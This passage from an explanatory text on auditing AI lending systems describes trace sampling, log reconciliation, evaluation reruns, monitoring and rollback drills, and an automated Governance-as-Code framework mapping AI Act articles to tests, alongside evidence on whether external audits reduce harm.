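The auditor picks 60 decisions at random from the loan system and asks for their traces. The auditor should not pick them from the event log, because that would exclude any decision the software failed to log. If 5% of traces are incomplete, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of finding a gap that affects 1% of traces, the auditor needs a sample of 300. The sample should include canary decisions, overturned recommendations and some of the oldest records.

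The auditor chooses a day and reconciles the counts in that day's log with the loan system and with an invoice that the credit bureau sends directly to the auditor. Matching totals are not enough, because a trace with 11 events and another with 13 give the same total as two traces with 12. The auditor then uses software that the lender did not write to check the inclusion proofs of the 60 traces against tree heads received at the time.

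To check a published evaluation, the auditor first gives stored answers from the test to new graders, then reruns the release on some of the same applications. Doing both lets the auditor distinguish a change in the graders from a change in the model. If the lender published an overturn rate of 2%, a rerun of 1,000 applications should produce about 20 overturned recommendations. Chance alone would produce 30 or more only about once in 50 attempts, so a count that high needs an explanation. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor can only regrade the stored answers.

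To test the monitors against a known fault, the auditor makes a faulty copy of the release and feeds it the previous day's 20,000 applications at their original pace, with the monitors connected and the mail system disconnected. The staff on duty know that a drill will take place that month, but not when or with which fault. A disabled output filter should raise an alert within minutes. A copy without the section on benefits might raise none, in which case the lender would have found a gap in its monitoring before an applicant did. The auditor times both the first alert and the correct diagnosis, because an alert saves little time if it leads engineers to the wrong cause.

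In a **rollback drill**, the auditor orders a rollback without warning and uses the release hashes in the log to find when the new release processed its last application. The old release processes real applications during the drill, so the lender should choose one it has recently run and considers safe, and 5% of traffic is enough. Changing a routing setting tests only the easy case, so once a year engineers should also rebuild an old release from storage on an empty machine.

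The time limits below are reasonable targets for the lender, not legal requirements.

| Test | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random decisions | Staff produce every complete trace within an hour | Engineers have to piece traces together by hand |
| A decision from three years ago | The trace, payslips, prompt and lending policy all open | The trace opens, but the policy it refers to is gone |
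| One day's counts | The records agree, or the lender has already explained each difference | The auditor is the first to notice a difference |
| Inclusion proofs | All match the tree heads the auditor already holds | The lender has to supply the tree heads |
| Rerun of an evaluation | The result lies within the published uncertainty, and failed runs are on file | The test set's hash has changed, or only successful runs exist |
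| Known faults | An alert comes within the time the lender had promised, and staff find the cause | A complaint would have been the first sign |
| Rollback | The old release has all the redirected traffic within 15 minutes and passes the fixed tests | The old prompt returns, but the old search index does not |
| Off switch | No letter leaves after the stop, and applications wait for a person | Letters in the queue still go out |
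| File on a past incident | Someone who was not involved can reconstruct it | Staff supply the times from memory |

Many companies would probably fail the first test, though it may sound trivial. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a survey in which half of the organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day.

### Turning articles of the Act into executable checks

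When audits are annual, a release can break a rule for months before anyone notices. Governance-as-Code, a framework Paul and Nandy published in 2026, automates part of the audit work by translating Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and some related duties into 43 yes-or-no tests.

| Group | Tests | Articles | Example of what a test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11 and 53 | Whether the model's supplier has published a summary of its training data |
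| Output monitoring | 5 | 10 and 13 | Whether advice changes with the user's implied age or income |
| Human oversight | 7 | 14 | Whether reviewers have enough capacity for their queue |
| Robustness | 9 | 15 | Whether the release resists a stated share of attacks |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | Whether the documents have changed since the last assessment |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | Whether someone could alter the log without detection |

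The software runs the tests before a release, at the release gate and during use. It stores each result and its threshold under the article it concerns. If a supervisor asks the lender about Article 14, the lender can search for that number and find every result on human oversight.

Paul and Nandy also tried the framework on a generator that produces 3,500 marketing texts a day. A manual audit by lawyers and engineers had confirmed eight problems in the advisory chatbot and four in the generator. The framework's tests found all 12, while the systems' existing documentation had flagged none. For instance, the chatbot ran at a temperature of 0.7 without logging it. The generator's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts but let through 34% of 150 claims designed to be technically true and still misleading. The automated audit of the chatbot took 18 hours, including 14 that people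 spent reviewing failures, so most of the time saved came from automating evidence collection.

Finding 12 out of 12 problems is encouraging but does not prove much, because a method that misses 22% of problems would still find 12 in a row about one time in 20. The comparison also provides little evidence about false alarms, or about problems that both methods missed, because it starts from problems that the manual audit confirmed.

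One of the 12 findings depends on what counts as detecting a deviation in quality. The chatbot's team reviewed 50 of its 12,000 answers a day, which according to the framework was far too few to detect a 5% deviation with 95% confidence. If detection means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, the team would need to review 59, so 50 is nearly enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the team could need about 380. A person has to choose one of these definitions before software can apply it.

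Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the tests cannot decide whether a system is high-risk. The tests also do not cover quality management, the conformity-assessment procedure or registration, and the eight measures of biased wording do not cover every bias. In the lender's incident, comparing hashes would have detected the shortened income guide and triggered a rerun of the tests. The release would still have passed, because no test application included maternity allowance.

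### Whether better evidence makes systems safer

The main objection to built-in governance is that a lender could build all four mechanisms, pass all 43 tests and still treat women on maternity leave unfairly. Complete records show that a company followed its procedures, and managers may come to care more about the records than about the applicants. When tests have fixed thresholds, engineers also know exactly the minimum they have to do to pass.

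Experience elsewhere gives the objection some support. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The law lets employers judge whether their tool is covered, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke the law. Makers of medical devices in the United States generally have 30 days to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Everhart and colleagues (2025), writing in *BMJ*, could confirm that this deadline was met for only about seven in ten reports. In the Alaska Airlines case, Boeing's procedures required a record of the factory work in which somebody removed the panel's bolts, but investigators found none.

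But these failures are visible only because somebody could compare the records with the rules. Evidence that outsiders can check lets a supervisor tell a careful company from a careless one and penalise the second, even though it does not make a company careful. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society organisations make a similar point about the largest models. They say the most demanding EU duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

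There is experimental evidence that outside checks can reduce harm. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared workplaces that California's safety regulator had inspected at random with similar ones it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. The evidence from finance is more mixed. Iliev (2010) studied an American rule that makes companies above a certain size assess their financial controls and have an auditor confirm the assessment. Companies just above the limit reported their earnings more cautiously than those just below it, but the cost of complying reduced the market value of small firms. Neither study concerns AI, and a supervisor may find a misread payslip harder to recognise than a missing guard rail.

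Claims about audit readiness deserve more suspicion than these studies do. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use several surveys to argue that companies have policies but cannot prove that they enforce them, and they propose a five-layer enforcement system that is still untested. In one survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their control of AI agents while actively monitoring only 47.1% of them. The security company Token Security co-produced that survey, and other figures come from IBM, EY and the audit firm Schellman, which all sell services that such numbers help to promote. Tallam also works for a vendor, the AI company Kamiwaza. The US Government Accountability Office, an independent source, found a similar problem in 2024, when only 5 of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive data on each of their AI uses. The problem is probably real, but the surveys do not reliably measure its size.

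Who pays the auditor may matter as much as what the auditor can see. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. The lender will probably have to choose its own auditor, but it can fix the fee in advance, have its board make the appointment and pay a second firm to repeat a few of the 60 trace checks.
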